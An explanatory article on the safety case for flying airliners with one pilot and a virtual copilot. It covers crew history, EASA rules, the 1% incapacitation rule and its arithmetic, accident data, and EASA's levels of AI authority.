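# Single-pilot airline operations with a virtual copilot: what the safety case requires

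## What is a virtual copilot, and why do airliners have two pilots?

A virtual copilot is a set of automated functions that would take over tasks from an airliner's second pilot. Some would be conventional software, and others would use machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. Large airliners must carry at least two pilots today. Manufacturers and researchers have proposed flying them with one, provided that this is at least as safe as flying with two. Regulators call that condition an equivalent level of safety.

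In a single-pilot operation (SiPO), one pilot flies from take-off to landing with no second pilot aboard to relieve them. This is easy to confuse with an extended minimum-crew operation (eMCO), in which two pilots are aboard and one of them rests away from the controls during parts of the cruise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, commissioned research on both and treats SiPO as something that might come "at a later stage".

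The difference matters for safety because only an eMCO pilot flying alone can wake a colleague, who will need some time to become fully alert. Harris (2023), in the review *Single-pilot airline operations*, expects eMCO aircraft to be developed from existing long-haul designs, and SiPO aircraft, probably flying shorter regional routes, to need a cockpit designed for one person.

A virtual copilot is one of several approaches to single-pilot operations (SiPO). *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), written for EASA, also lists a trained backup on board, such as a flight attendant, and a ground operator who supports the pilot or takes over the flight. Harris regards onboard automation and ground support as two ends of a continuum, because even a highly automated airliner would need some help from the ground.

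### What the second pilot is for

An airliner's two pilots divide the work by role as well as rank. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, talks to air traffic control, reads checklists and assists the pilot flying. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next.

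Much of the protection comes from the cross-check, in which one crew member independently checks what the other has done or decided. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, call it one of the cornerstones of flying with a crew and a guard against slips, lapses and mistakes. The second pilot also shares the work when something breaks, and can land the aircraft if the other pilot is incapacitated, meaning no longer able to fly safely.

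### From five people to two

Crews used to be much larger. The Boeing Stratocruiser, a long-range airliner from the years after the Second World War, needed five people (Barnhart, *Going Solo*, 2009). The captain and first officer flew with a flight engineer, who sat sideways facing an array of analogue gauges and monitored the aircraft's systems. A navigator worked out the position with charts, a sextant and a lot of arithmetic. A radio operator tuned the bulky radios and sent position reports.

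Each of these specialists left when equipment could do the job. Transistors made radios small and reliable enough for the pilots to operate themselves. Radio beacons on the ground replaced the navigator over land, and inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own measured movements, did the same over oceans. The flight engineer lasted longest. In the late 1970s, microprocessors made onboard systems smaller and more reliable, and Boeing moved to a crew of two for its 757 and 767. The change took decades to spread through the world's fleets, and Smithsonian Magazine (2017) reported that a handful of old 747 freighters still flew with an engineer.

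Unions fought some of these reductions. The Boeing 737 had a crew of three when it appeared in the late 1960s, partly because of the policy of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the large North American pilots' union. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* defends that policy by arguing that a third person protected against incapacitation and high workload. Barnhart writes that long and detailed study found no harm to safety from a crew of two. Barnhart also argues that extra people can make a cockpit less safe, because managing working relationships takes attention away from flying, and points to some well-known accidents of the 1970s.

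Supporters of single-pilot flying see it as a continuation of this trend. Joe Houghton, a vice president at Airbus's training centre in Miami, told a conference in 2018 that one pilot was probably the "next logical step" (Werfelman, 2018). The analogy is weaker than it looks, because removing the navigator and the engineer still left two pilots to check each other. Removing one of those pilots would end the human cross-check.

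*The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), published by Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), which funds aircraft research, recommends asking why an airliner needs two pilots. It warns that a designer who copies the second pilot's duties one by one may build a "mechanical horse" when a car would serve better. That is a fair point about duties, but the designer still has to find some other protection against the remaining pilot's mistakes.

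### Today's rule, and the small jets that one pilot may fly

EU rules require two pilots in commercial air transport on all turbojet aeroplanes and on aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airlines may use a single pilot only on certain turboprops, and only under certain conditions. Flying an airliner with one pilot would therefore require a change in the law as well as a new cockpit.

EASA has certified several small business jets for one pilot, including the Cessna Citation 525, the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet. An aircraft's type certificate sets the smallest crew that can fly it, but operating rules can require a larger crew when passengers are paying. Rutten and colleagues explain that single-pilot approval also has conditions. The pilot must sit on the left, the aircraft must carry the equipment named in its flight manual (for the HondaJet, this includes a working autopilot),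 and the owner must get fresh approval before significantly altering the cockpit that EASA evaluated.

These jets prove that one trained person can handle a fast, complex aircraft, but not that an airliner flown the same way would be safe enough. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aeroplanes, including looser requirements on system failures, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers. For that reason, Rutten and colleagues reject the simplest form of SiPO, in which airlines would fly today's airliners with one pilot and change only the rules and the training.

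A recent American case shows that the number of pilots required can depend on an aircraft's certification category. Some older Citations, such as the CE-501 and CE-551, are certified as small aeroplanes, and one pilot may fly them if they have the right equipment. The similar CE-500, CE-550 and CE-560 are certified in the airliner category and need two. From 1984 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted exemptions that let one pilot fly these two-pilot variants too, reasoning that no data specifically showed a loss of safety. It ended the exemptions in September 2026. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) cites safety concerns and widespread non-compliance with the exemptions. The FAA may yet allow single-pilot flights in these variants again. In October the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said that extra training and aircraft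 modifications could warrant consideration, according to Ryan (2026), in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*.

### Who wants the change, and what it would save

Airbus, Boeing and Embraer have worked on technology for single-pilot airliners, and NASA has run a large research programme on the subject. Many in the industry expect freight flights to move to a single pilot first. Harris cites a Boeing research executive who thought it would be a "couple of decades" before passengers would accept the idea.

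The original motive for removing a pilot was cost. By Harris's figures, pilots account for almost 7% of an airline's operating costs, and estimates of the saving from removing one of them run from 2% to 4% of the cost of a flight. Another estimate in the same review, based on the Boeing 737-300, is $1.25 million to $4.38 million per aircraft over 25 years, or roughly $50,000 to $175,000 a year. That is not much for an aircraft that may need ten pilots on the payroll. Removing a pilot would save a larger share of crew costs on small regional aircraft. ATI estimates that the flight deck accounts for about 76% of those costs on aircraft with fewer than 100 seats, against 67% on an airliner with three cabin crew.

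The business case for SiPO depends on having fewer ground staff than the first officers they replace. If every flight had its own ground operator, the airline would save very little, because it would only have moved the first officer's job to the ground.

The other common argument for SiPO is pilot supply. Boeing forecast a need for 612,000 new airline pilots between 2021 and 2040, and other forecasters expected a US shortage of 35,000 to 40,000 by 2035. These forecasts depend heavily on expected growth in air travel (over 60% of Boeing's figure is for expansion), and Boeing has a commercial interest in that growth because it sells aircraft. SiPO would also create a supply problem of its own, because every SiPO pilot would have to be a captain, and new airline pilots now gain much of their experience as first officers.

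The appeal of eMCO is on long-haul flights. Airlines add a third or fourth pilot to very long flights so that the crew can rest in turn, and they might need fewer pilots if one of two could sleep while the other flew. But legal limits on duty time largely determine when the extra pilots are required, and eMCO by itself wouldn't change those limits. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that legislators planned to relax them for eMCO, so they expected no economic benefit. eMCO would also add costs. Manufacturers would have to develop systems to detect an incapacitated pilot, keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot takes over, and keep the workload manageable for one person. Airlines would have to write new procedures and train crews in them. The commercial case for eMCO therefore depends on changing both the crew rule and the legal duty limits.

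Pilots' unions lead the opposition. ALPA says the risks of single-pilot operations far outweigh the savings, and cites more than a decade of NASA and FAA research. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign against eMCO, bringing in cabin crew, air traffic controllers, engineers and ground staff. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that each pilot catches the other's errors, that two people can share the work in an emergency, and that if one pilot is incapacitated the other can still fly. The unions have jobs at stake and the manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but the unions' safety argument still has to be met on its merits. EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as flying with two pilots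 at the controls.

### The machine colleague

Engineers were building "intelligent co-pilots" well before recent advances in machine learning. Harris describes several early projects, including the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), which compared the pilot's inputs with the state of the aircraft and its surroundings to detect significant differences from what was expected. These projects had limited success, largely because of the limits of 1990s computers.

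The phrase "one pilot supported by a virtual copilot" appears in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from March 2021 (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues). The contributors came from Airbus, Thales, Safran and other companies and research bodies, mostly French, and worked under a research programme in Toulouse. The phrase is only an explanation in brackets of "Single Pilot Operations", in a list of what might become possible if machine learning proves effective. Nearby, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* suggests that such a system might listen to air traffic control's instructions, monitor the aircraft, spot a conflict or a malfunction, and offer the pilot options for conducting the flight.

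Delseny and colleagues restricted their analysis to programs that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. A runway detector, for example, might learn from pictures in which people have marked the runway. This restriction excludes a copilot that keeps changing its behaviour as it flies. The basic difficulty remains, because data determine what such a program does, while the established standards for aviation software assume that engineers wrote its instructions.

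Anyone who wants approval for a virtual copilot will need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A central part of it concerns failure conditions. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. Engineers go through the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one were lost or went wrong, and grade the result. The worse the grade, the more backup the design needs and the more rigorous its development has to be. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes attaches a probability target to each grade:

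| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | No target |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work, possible injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | Below 1 in 10 million |
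| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion |

A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. No manufacturer can show a rate of one in a billion hours by test flying alone, so the safety argument has to rest mostly on the design: independent backups, known component failure rates, and disciplined development.

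The scale applies to equipment, so human copilots don't have to meet a numerical target for how rarely they mishear air traffic control. When a machine does the listening, its mishearings become failure conditions, and each needs a grade and a target.

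## What would a safety case have to prove?

Engineers often lay out a safety case as a tree. The claim they want to establish stands at the top, narrower claims branch out below it, and evidence supports each branch. For an airliner with one pilot and a virtual copilot, the tree might look like this:

- Top claim: the flight is at least as safe as it would be with two pilots.
  - Workload: one pilot can do everything the virtual copilot leaves to them, in every phase of flight and on a bad day.
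  - Cross-checking: something other than the pilot catches the pilot's mistakes as reliably as a second pilot does now.
  - Incapacitation: if the pilot can no longer fly safely, the aircraft still lands safely.
  - Technical failures: the pilot and the virtual copilot cope with broken equipment as well as two pilots do.
  - The virtual copilot's own errors: bad advice, missed warnings and unwanted actions are rare enough for the harm they could do.
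  - Security: an attacker cannot use the new systems or radio links to endanger the flight.

All six of the lower claims have to hold. For example, a system's ability to land the aircraft after the pilot has a heart attack does not help when a healthy pilot sets the wrong altitude.

### How safe is flying with two pilots?

The top claim is a comparison, so it needs a baseline. One candidate is EASA's one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failure conditions. Real accidents are far more common. NASA slides based on Boeing's statistics list 388 accidents that destroyed the aircraft or killed at least one person in 244 million jet departures from 2007 to 2016, or about 1.6 per million flights.

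The two figures don't conflict. The one-in-a-billion target applies to each failure condition separately, and an airliner has many of them. It also covers only equipment, but investigators find human error in most accidents. A manufacturer could therefore meet every equipment target and still fall short of the top claim, because lone pilots made mistakes that a second pilot would have caught.

Regulators also cannot settle the comparison by approving the aircraft and watching the accident rate. The NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that a safety change can take up to six years to show in the statistics when fatal accidents are as rare as one in ten million flights.

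For eMCO, EASA's researchers built the baseline from scenarios describing how two pilots now coordinate a flight, control the aircraft, manage its path and deal with surprises. They then asked what changes when one pilot is asleep. Rutten, Zon and Roelen were repeatedly unable to estimate how well the systems supporting the remaining pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given details of them.

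### What would count as evidence?

The certification rules for large aeroplanes already require a manufacturer to justify the crew size by workload, including the work of controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. For a crew of one, the natural evidence is simulator flights in which ordinary airline pilots face failures, with their errors counted as well as their opinions collected. Some of those flights should be long and uneventful before anything goes wrong. In their SiPO report, Rutten and colleagues expect the lone pilot mostly to monitor, with sudden and unpredictable demands for decisions. They note that little is understood about how such jumps in workload affect performance.

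To compare a virtual copilot's cross-checking with a human's, researchers would have to find out which mistakes pilots make on ordinary flights and how many the other pilot catches, then test how many of the same mistakes the virtual copilot catches. Rutten and colleagues think a machine could check several predictable tasks but not every relevant situation. In the remaining situations, pilots would have to check their own work. That is a weak check, because a pilot who has misheard an altitude will probably compare the setting with the same misheard number.

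Data on what human crews do well is mostly missing. Airlines put trained observers in cockpits for the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), but the programme concentrates on threats and errors. Holbrook and colleagues found that pilots and controllers rarely report what they do well, because adapting to small disturbances is part of the job.

For technical failures, the manufacturer would have to regrade the failure conditions with one pilot in the cockpit, because existing approvals rely partly on the crew. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a joint working group of the FAA and industry, explains that regulators sometimes accept less precise or less rigorously developed equipment on the assumption that pilots will compensate for it. For example, some of the holding patterns stored in navigation databases are wrong, and pilots have to check the one they select.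 Every allowance of this kind needs to be reassessed for a single pilot, since a failure graded as major with two pilots might be hazardous with one.

The virtual copilot's errors need the same grading, including when it wrongly stays silent or acts. Evidence about its machine-learned parts must come from their data, training and verification as well as from tests.

Security is hard to include in a calculation of failure probabilities. An engineer can estimate how often a component breaks by chance, but an attacker picks the worst moment and may strike many aircraft at once. Useful evidence would include an analysis of every way in, attempts by specialists to break in, and proof that the aircraft stays safe after losing satellite navigation or its link to the ground. Jamming and spoofing (broadcasting false navigation signals) already disrupt flights. Manufacturers are working on defences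 but, as Rutten and colleagues point out, they do not publish the details, so outsiders may never be able to judge this part of the safety case.

### The 1% rule

The incapacitation branch has the best-developed risk calculations, because aviation doctors have long had to decide which pilots with medical conditions may keep flying. Their guide is the 1% rule, which lets a pilot fly in a crew of two if the chance of incapacitation over the coming year is no more than 1%. British specialists proposed it at a cardiology workshop in 1984. According to *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* (Evans, 2009), the rule applies to any illness that might strike suddenly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, endorses it. Canada allows 2%, and as of 2023 the FAA did not use the rule.

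Mitchell and Evans set out the reasoning in a paper of 2004. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Refreshing the "1% Rule"*, a presentation by two FAA researchers, break it into steps:

1. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000. A 1% risk spread evenly over them comes to about one incapacitation per million hours.
2. About a tenth of flight time is critical, meaning that the aircraft is below 1,500 feet and the other pilot has little time to react. During the rest of the flight, the second pilot always takes over successfully.
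3. In a critical phase, the second pilot fails to take over about once in 100 incapacitations.

Multiplying the three gives the rate of fatal accidents:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

That is the familiar target for a catastrophic failure. The doctors matched it deliberately because they wanted a pilot's failure to be no more dangerous than a machine's.

The least certain number is the one in 100. It comes from simulator drills that Chapman, the medical director of a large British airline, reported in 1984. In each drill, the pilot flying pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. According to *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004), observers judged that two of 800 such drills, or one in 400, would have ended in an accident. When another 500 drills added a major system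 failure, the figure was eight, or about one in 60. The crews knew that an incapacitation was coming, so the rule uses one in 100 instead of one in 400 to allow for the lack of surprise.

Other crews did much worse in a simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen. Pilots took an average of a minute and a half to notice a subtle incapacitation, and a quarter of the sessions ended in a crash. The crews insisted they would never let it happen in a real aeroplane.

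### The same calculation for one pilot

Greenhaw and Tvaryanas give a general formula that makes the change easy to see. In slightly simplified notation:

accidents per hour = N × [P × C + (1 − P) × R]

N is the number of incapacitations per hour, and P is the share of flight time that is critical. C is the chance that an incapacitation in a critical phase causes an accident, and R is the chance that one during the rest of the flight does. With two pilots, the 1% rule sets R to zero, because the other pilot has plenty of time to take over in the cruise.

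With one pilot, R cannot be zero, because nobody else aboard can land the aircraft. A collapse in mid-cruise will cause an accident unless some system notices, takes control, chooses an airport and lands. If this chain of detection and recovery fails equally often in every phase of flight, P drops out of the formula, and the accident rate is N multiplied by the chain's failure rate. With N at one in a million and a target of one in a billion, the chain may fail at most once in 1,000 incapacitations.

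That is ten times better than the performance expected of a human second pilot under the rule. Most of what the safety case must prove concerns the cruise, where the aircraft spends most of its time. Even if recovery near the ground were perfect, the chain must not fail at altitude more than about once in 900 incapacitations.

Stricter medical examinations could not close the gap. If the automatic chain were only as reliable as a human copilot, failing one time in 100, the pilot's yearly risk of incapacitation would have to be 0.1% or less. Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The Annual Incapacitation Rate of Commercial Pilots*, counted 40 incapacitations, in flight and off duty, among 16,145 British commercial pilots in one year. That is a rate of 0.25%, so the average pilot would exceed the limit.

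Because pilots are rarely incapacitated, most of a monitor's alarms could be false. If a monitor wrongly detected a collapse once in 10,000 flight hours, and real collapses occurred once in a million, false alarms would outnumber real ones by 100 to one. The manufacturer would therefore have to prove that both necessary and unnecessary takeovers are safe.

All of this assumes a target of one in a billion. But the top claim is that the operation is as safe as one with two pilots, which can be harder to meet. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas found that modern flights spend about 3% of their time in the critical phase, not 10%, and they tried failure rates for the second pilot of one in 100, 200 and 400. With those figures, incapacitation causes only 0.9 to 3.5 accidents per ten billion hours of two-pilot flight. To match that, an automatic chain could fail only once in about 3,300 to 13,000 incapacitations.

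If second pilots really failed a quarter of the time, as in the study by Harper and colleagues, a machine that failed one time in 40 could match the original rule's two-pilot crew. How reliable the machine has to be depends heavily on how reliable human copilots are, and the main evidence for that is a set of drills from more than 40 years ago.

### How often do pilots become incapacitated?

The pilot incapacitation rate matters a great deal if the safety case must meet a fixed numerical target. It cancels out if the case must instead show that single-pilot operations are as safe as two-pilot operations, provided that the same sort of pilots would be flying.

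DeJohn and colleagues found 39 incapacitations at US airlines between 1993 and 1998, in which a crew member could perform no duties, and 11 impairments, in which the person could still perform some. The airlines flew 85.7 million hours in that period, which gives 0.45 incapacitations per million flight hours. Each aircraft had at least two crew members, so the rate per pilot was about half that.

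EASA's SiPO report cites the same study but misprints the rate as 0.45 per 10 million hours, which is ten times too low. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report from the same project, gives the correct figure. Anyone who relied on the misprint would set a requirement for the automatic chain that was ten times too lenient.

None of these rates measures subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot stays upright and answers questions but thinks slowly or misses things. DeJohn and colleagues suspected that even their count of impairments was too low, since mild cases should be at least as common as severe ones and pilots have good reason not to report themselves. For the EASA project, researchers surveyed European pilots through airlines and unions in late 2023. Among the 4,161 who answered questions on this subject, a pilot noticed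 subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours.

That is 2,000 times the rate in the 1% rule, but the number is uncertain. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and Rutten and colleagues assume that the answers include partial incapacitation and severe tiredness. Pilots with an incident to report may have been more likely to respond, and unions that oppose SiPO helped distribute the survey. But pilots could report only what they noticed, so the true rate may also be higher.

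The table shows how often the automatic chain could fail at each rate and still meet a target of one accident in a billion hours, assuming every failure of the chain causes an accident.

| Source of the rate | Cases per million hours | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rule | 1.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| DeJohn and colleagues, US airlines | 0.45 | 1 in 450 |
| The same study as misprinted in the SiPO report | 0.045 | 1 in 45 |
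| Evans and Radcliffe, British pilots | 0.28 | 1 in 280 |
| EASA project's survey, subtle cases | 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |

Excluding the misprint, the rates for outright incapacitation are within a factor of about four of each other, and one in 1,000 is a sensible, slightly cautious requirement. The last row is too harsh, because most tired or distracted pilots land without incident. But if one subtle case in 1,000 would end in an accident without a colleague's help, there would be two potential accidents per million hours, more than from all heart attacks and seizures combined. Nobody knows the real share, because airlines do not systematically report partial incapacitation.

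Averages also hide differences between pilots. In the American data, incapacitation became more common with age. SiPO would use only captains, who tend to be older than first officers.

### What accident records show

The clearest evidence for keeping a second pilot comes from US accident data for 1980 to 1989, published in an FAA advisory circular and summarised by Rutten and colleagues. In on-demand commercial flying, such as charter flights, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time.

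Australian records show the same pattern. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilot Incapacitation* covers 98 cases between 1975 and 2006, most of them in airline operations. Ten ended in fatal accidents, and in all ten the pilot was flying alone.

These figures are strong evidence against flying alone with nothing to take over, but weaker evidence about flying alone with a good automatic system, which those charter aircraft did not have. The American data don't include flight hours, so nobody can turn them into rates, and a charter pilot who fell ill and landed safely may not appear in an accident database. Even if second pilots failed once in every 17 incapacitations, a run of 51 successes would still occur about one time in 20, so the airlines' perfect record is consistent with the rule's one in 100 but too short to confirm it.

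Earlier airline crews did not always prevent an accident when a pilot became incapacitated. DeJohn and colleagues describe a survey of 17 airline pilots who died of heart disease on duty between 1961 and 1968. Five of the cases ended in accidents, which killed 148 people. ICAO's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* attributes the improvement since then to training, and says training can virtually eliminate the risk from physical incapacitation in a crew of two or more. So the virtual copilot has to match a second pilot who has practised taking over.

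### When pilot and backup fail together

The 1% rule multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. That assumption is reasonable for heart problems in two pilots, but often not for other causes. DeJohn and colleagues found that none of the 39 full incapacitations led to an accident, but two of the milder impairments did. In one, the captain's contact lenses distorted the view of the runway in rain and fog. In the other, a cargo DC-8 crashed on approach after the captain had been awake for 40 of the previous 66 hours and the first officer for 47. The second pilot was no safeguard because both pilots were exhausted.

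A virtual copilot does not get tired, which is an advantage, but a single cause could still make both it and the pilot fail. Smoke from an electrical fire could overcome the pilot while the fire destroys the computers. A faulty sensor could feed the same wrong airspeed to the pilot's display and to the virtual copilot, so the two would agree. Loss of cabin pressure could also be a shared cause. Two of the 39 American incapacitations happened on one Boeing 727 after its flight engineer accidentally depressurised it at 33,000 feet. The first officer put on an oxygen mask and descended.

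If one incapacitation in 100 had a cause that also disabled the recovery system, then however reliable the system was otherwise, it would fail in at least one incapacitation in 100, which is ten times the allowance. Evidence of independence therefore matters as much as the failure rate of any one part. This evidence would include separate sensors, power supplies and computers, and tests in smoke and without cabin pressure.

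An incapacitated pilot can also interfere with the controls. During one approach, a Boeing 737 first officer had a seizure, pushed the right rudder pedal all the way down and slumped over the controls. The aircraft had descended to 1,000 feet in a turn before flight attendants could pull the first officer clear so the captain could recover the aircraft. An Airbus A300 captain who had a stroke while landing applied take-off power on the taxiway, and did so again after the first officer reduced it. Testing a recovery system only against a pilot who stops moving would not cover either case.

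### Accidents that crews cause and accidents they prevent

Incapacitation is only one part of the safety case. For the other parts, accident records have a more serious flaw, because they leave out the accidents that crews prevented.

Investigators find human error in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents, and some companies have concluded that fewer humans would mean fewer accidents. Uber made roughly that argument for pilotless air taxis in 2016. Holbrook and colleagues answer with a story from the Second World War. Analysts who wanted to armour bombers mapped the bullet holes on the aircraft that came back, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not returned.

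Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, used the same 244 million departures and 388 accidents to estimate how often pilots step in to manage a malfunction, compared with how often their errors contribute to an accident. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, crews contributed to about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of flights, they did so about 48.8 million times. That is more than 157,000 interventions for every accident involving pilot error.

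Holbrook's figure covers all malfunctions that crews handled, however minor, so the ratio does not mean that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they cause. The 20% comes from the FAA and industry working group, which had LOSA observations from 9,155 flights. The group reported that a malfunction was "a threat" on a fifth of normal flights and noted that most malfunctions do not lead to accidents or incidents. The 310 accidents are also an estimate, because Holbrook applied a general percentage to the total and did not go through the investigations.

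Crews would prevent as many accidents as they help to cause if just one malfunction in 157,000 would have ended in disaster without them. That seems a low threshold, and it counts only malfunctions. The working group also found bad weather on almost 60% of flights, and only one flight in ten went exactly as first planned. On these figures, the case for having a human in the cockpit looks strong. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, warn that taking people out before understanding what they contribute "introduces unknown risks".

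But the NASA estimate compares a crew with no crew, while SiPO keeps one pilot, who would presumably handle many of those 48.8 million malfunctions without trouble. The 80% figure is also weak evidence for the other side. The airliners in those accidents generally had two pilots, so the cross-check had already failed, and the figure excludes mistakes that a colleague caught in time to prevent an accident.

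To support its claims on cross-checking and technical failures, a manufacturer would need to know how often having a second pilot changes the outcome. LOSA observers could record each time one pilot corrects the other and each problem that takes two people to solve. In 2019, Holbrook and colleagues recommended collecting roughly this kind of observation, for reasons unrelated to removing a pilot.

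## Which of the second pilot's tasks could a machine take over?

Machines already do part of almost everything a second pilot does. Warning systems monitor the flight path, electronic checklists display the procedure for a failure, and some aircraft can land themselves. Most of the remaining work involves noticing the other pilot's mistakes and pointing them out in time.

| Task | What conventional automation does | What developers propose to add with machine learning | What remains unsolved |
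|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the flight path | Warns of terrain, traffic, stalls and altitude errors | Compare the flight with the clearance and with the pilot's apparent plan | Telling a mistake from a deliberate change of plan |
| Radio | Carries some clearances as text | Recognise speech, suggest frequencies, read clearances back | Poor audio, unusual requests, negotiating with a controller |
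| Checklists and failures | Displays the procedure and ticks off steps that sensors can confirm | Diagnose the failure and carry out the steps | Skipped steps, and failures that no checklist covers |
| Configuring the aircraft | Warns if the flaps are wrong for take-off | Move the flaps and landing gear as part of a wider assistant | Movements at the wrong moment |
| Cross-checking | Flags some implausible entries | Compare the pilot's actions with what the situation calls for | Independence from the pilot's data and reasoning |
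| Joint decisions | Lists airports within range | Set out options, risks and uncertainties | Weighing the risks, and changing a pilot's mind |
| Watching the colleague | On some aircraft, prompts a pilot who has touched nothing for a while | Detect fatigue, overload and incapacitation with cameras and body sensors | Reliable detection, especially of subtle cases |

Configuring the aircraft looks like the easiest of these jobs to hand over. On an ordinary approach, a simple rule based on speed and distance could lower the flaps and landing gear without machine learning. But a pilot who moves the flap lever for a colleague also checks the request. If the pilot flying calls for flaps while the aircraft is too fast, a good pilot monitoring points out the speed and doesn't move the lever. Many of the second pilot's tasks include a check like this, which is lost if a designer automates only the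 action.

Near a busy airport, a controller may give a new heading, altitude and speed in one radio message, and a pilot reads them back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024) gives the modest example of an AI program that could pick a new radio frequency out of the controller's speech and suggest it to the pilot. The pilot checks the suggestion, then either tunes the radio by hand or lets the program send the frequency to the radio. EASA notes that the two versions would need different levels of assessment. Neither would help a pilot explain an unusual problem or turn down an instruction that the aircraft cannot safely follow.

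Automation has gone further with emergencies. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list functions already in service on some aircraft: an automatic descent after a loss of cabin pressure, an automatic landing when the pilot can no longer fly, guidance to an airfield within range when a single-engine aircraft loses power, and an automatic response to collision warnings. Each deals with one well-defined event. Many of the support systems that researchers had studied for single-pilot flying were very similar to the existing descent and landing functions.

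Joint decisions are harder to specify. Many airlines teach crews a method called FORDEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). Suppose a hydraulic system fails an hour from the destination. The pilots establish what still works, how much fuel they have, and then which airports they can reach. The nearest may have a short, wet runway, while a longer runway may mean another 40 minutes in a damaged aircraft. The captain decides, the two pilots divide the work, and later they check whether the facts have changed. A computer can already collect most of the facts and list the options, but weighing a short runway against a longer flight takes judgement. A colleague may help most with the final check, because reopening a decision is hardest for the person who made it.

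### Who is in charge: EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority people hand over to them. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out four levels, from background data processing (Level 0) to advanced automation (Level 3). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of the latest *Concept Paper*, explains how the levels are subdivided.

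| Level | What the AI does | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | People; the AI has no link to any decision |
| 1A | Adds to what the pilot can perceive | The pilot decides and acts |
| 1B | Suggests a decision or an action | The pilot decides and acts |
| 2A (cooperation) | Carries out a task that the pilot has assigned | The pilot keeps full authority and can override |
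| 2B (collaboration, or human-AI teaming) | Shares the pilot's goals, and takes some decisions and acts on them | The pilot gives up part of the authority, but supervises and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | The AI; a person at a distance steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | The AI; no person is involved |

The program that suggests radio frequencies belongs at Level 1B. EASA's example for Level 2A is an experimental taxiing system from Boeing. It receives a taxi clearance by radio, reads it back to the controller and plans a route. Once the pilots have confirmed the route, the system drives the aircraft along it, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles. Today's crew of two would watch and could disconnect the system at any time.

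The system sends the readback to the controller without either pilot's approval, which gives it some of the authority that defines Level 2B. EASA still classifies it as 2A because it assigns each system to the level it matches most closely. That is reasonable for classification, but a safety case would have to examine each piece of authority separately, because a single unsupervised action can do harm whatever the system's overall level.

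A virtual copilot would probably need functions at several levels. It might suggest a diversion airport (1B), lower the landing gear on request (2A) and manage a failure while the pilot flies (2B). A pilot who collapsed could no longer supervise or override the automation, so it would need Level 3 authority, perhaps with a ground operator overseeing it remotely. A single-pilot airliner therefore needs Level 3 functions available on every flight, even if it almost never uses them.

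### Proxima, EASA's imaginary copilot

In 2024 EASA found "no compelling example" of a Level 2 system outside research, so a task force of its scientific committee described a hypothetical one in some detail. The system, Proxima, is a Level 2B virtual copilot for large airliners with a single pilot. EASA presents it as a first description of what might be possible once Level 2B systems reach their full potential.

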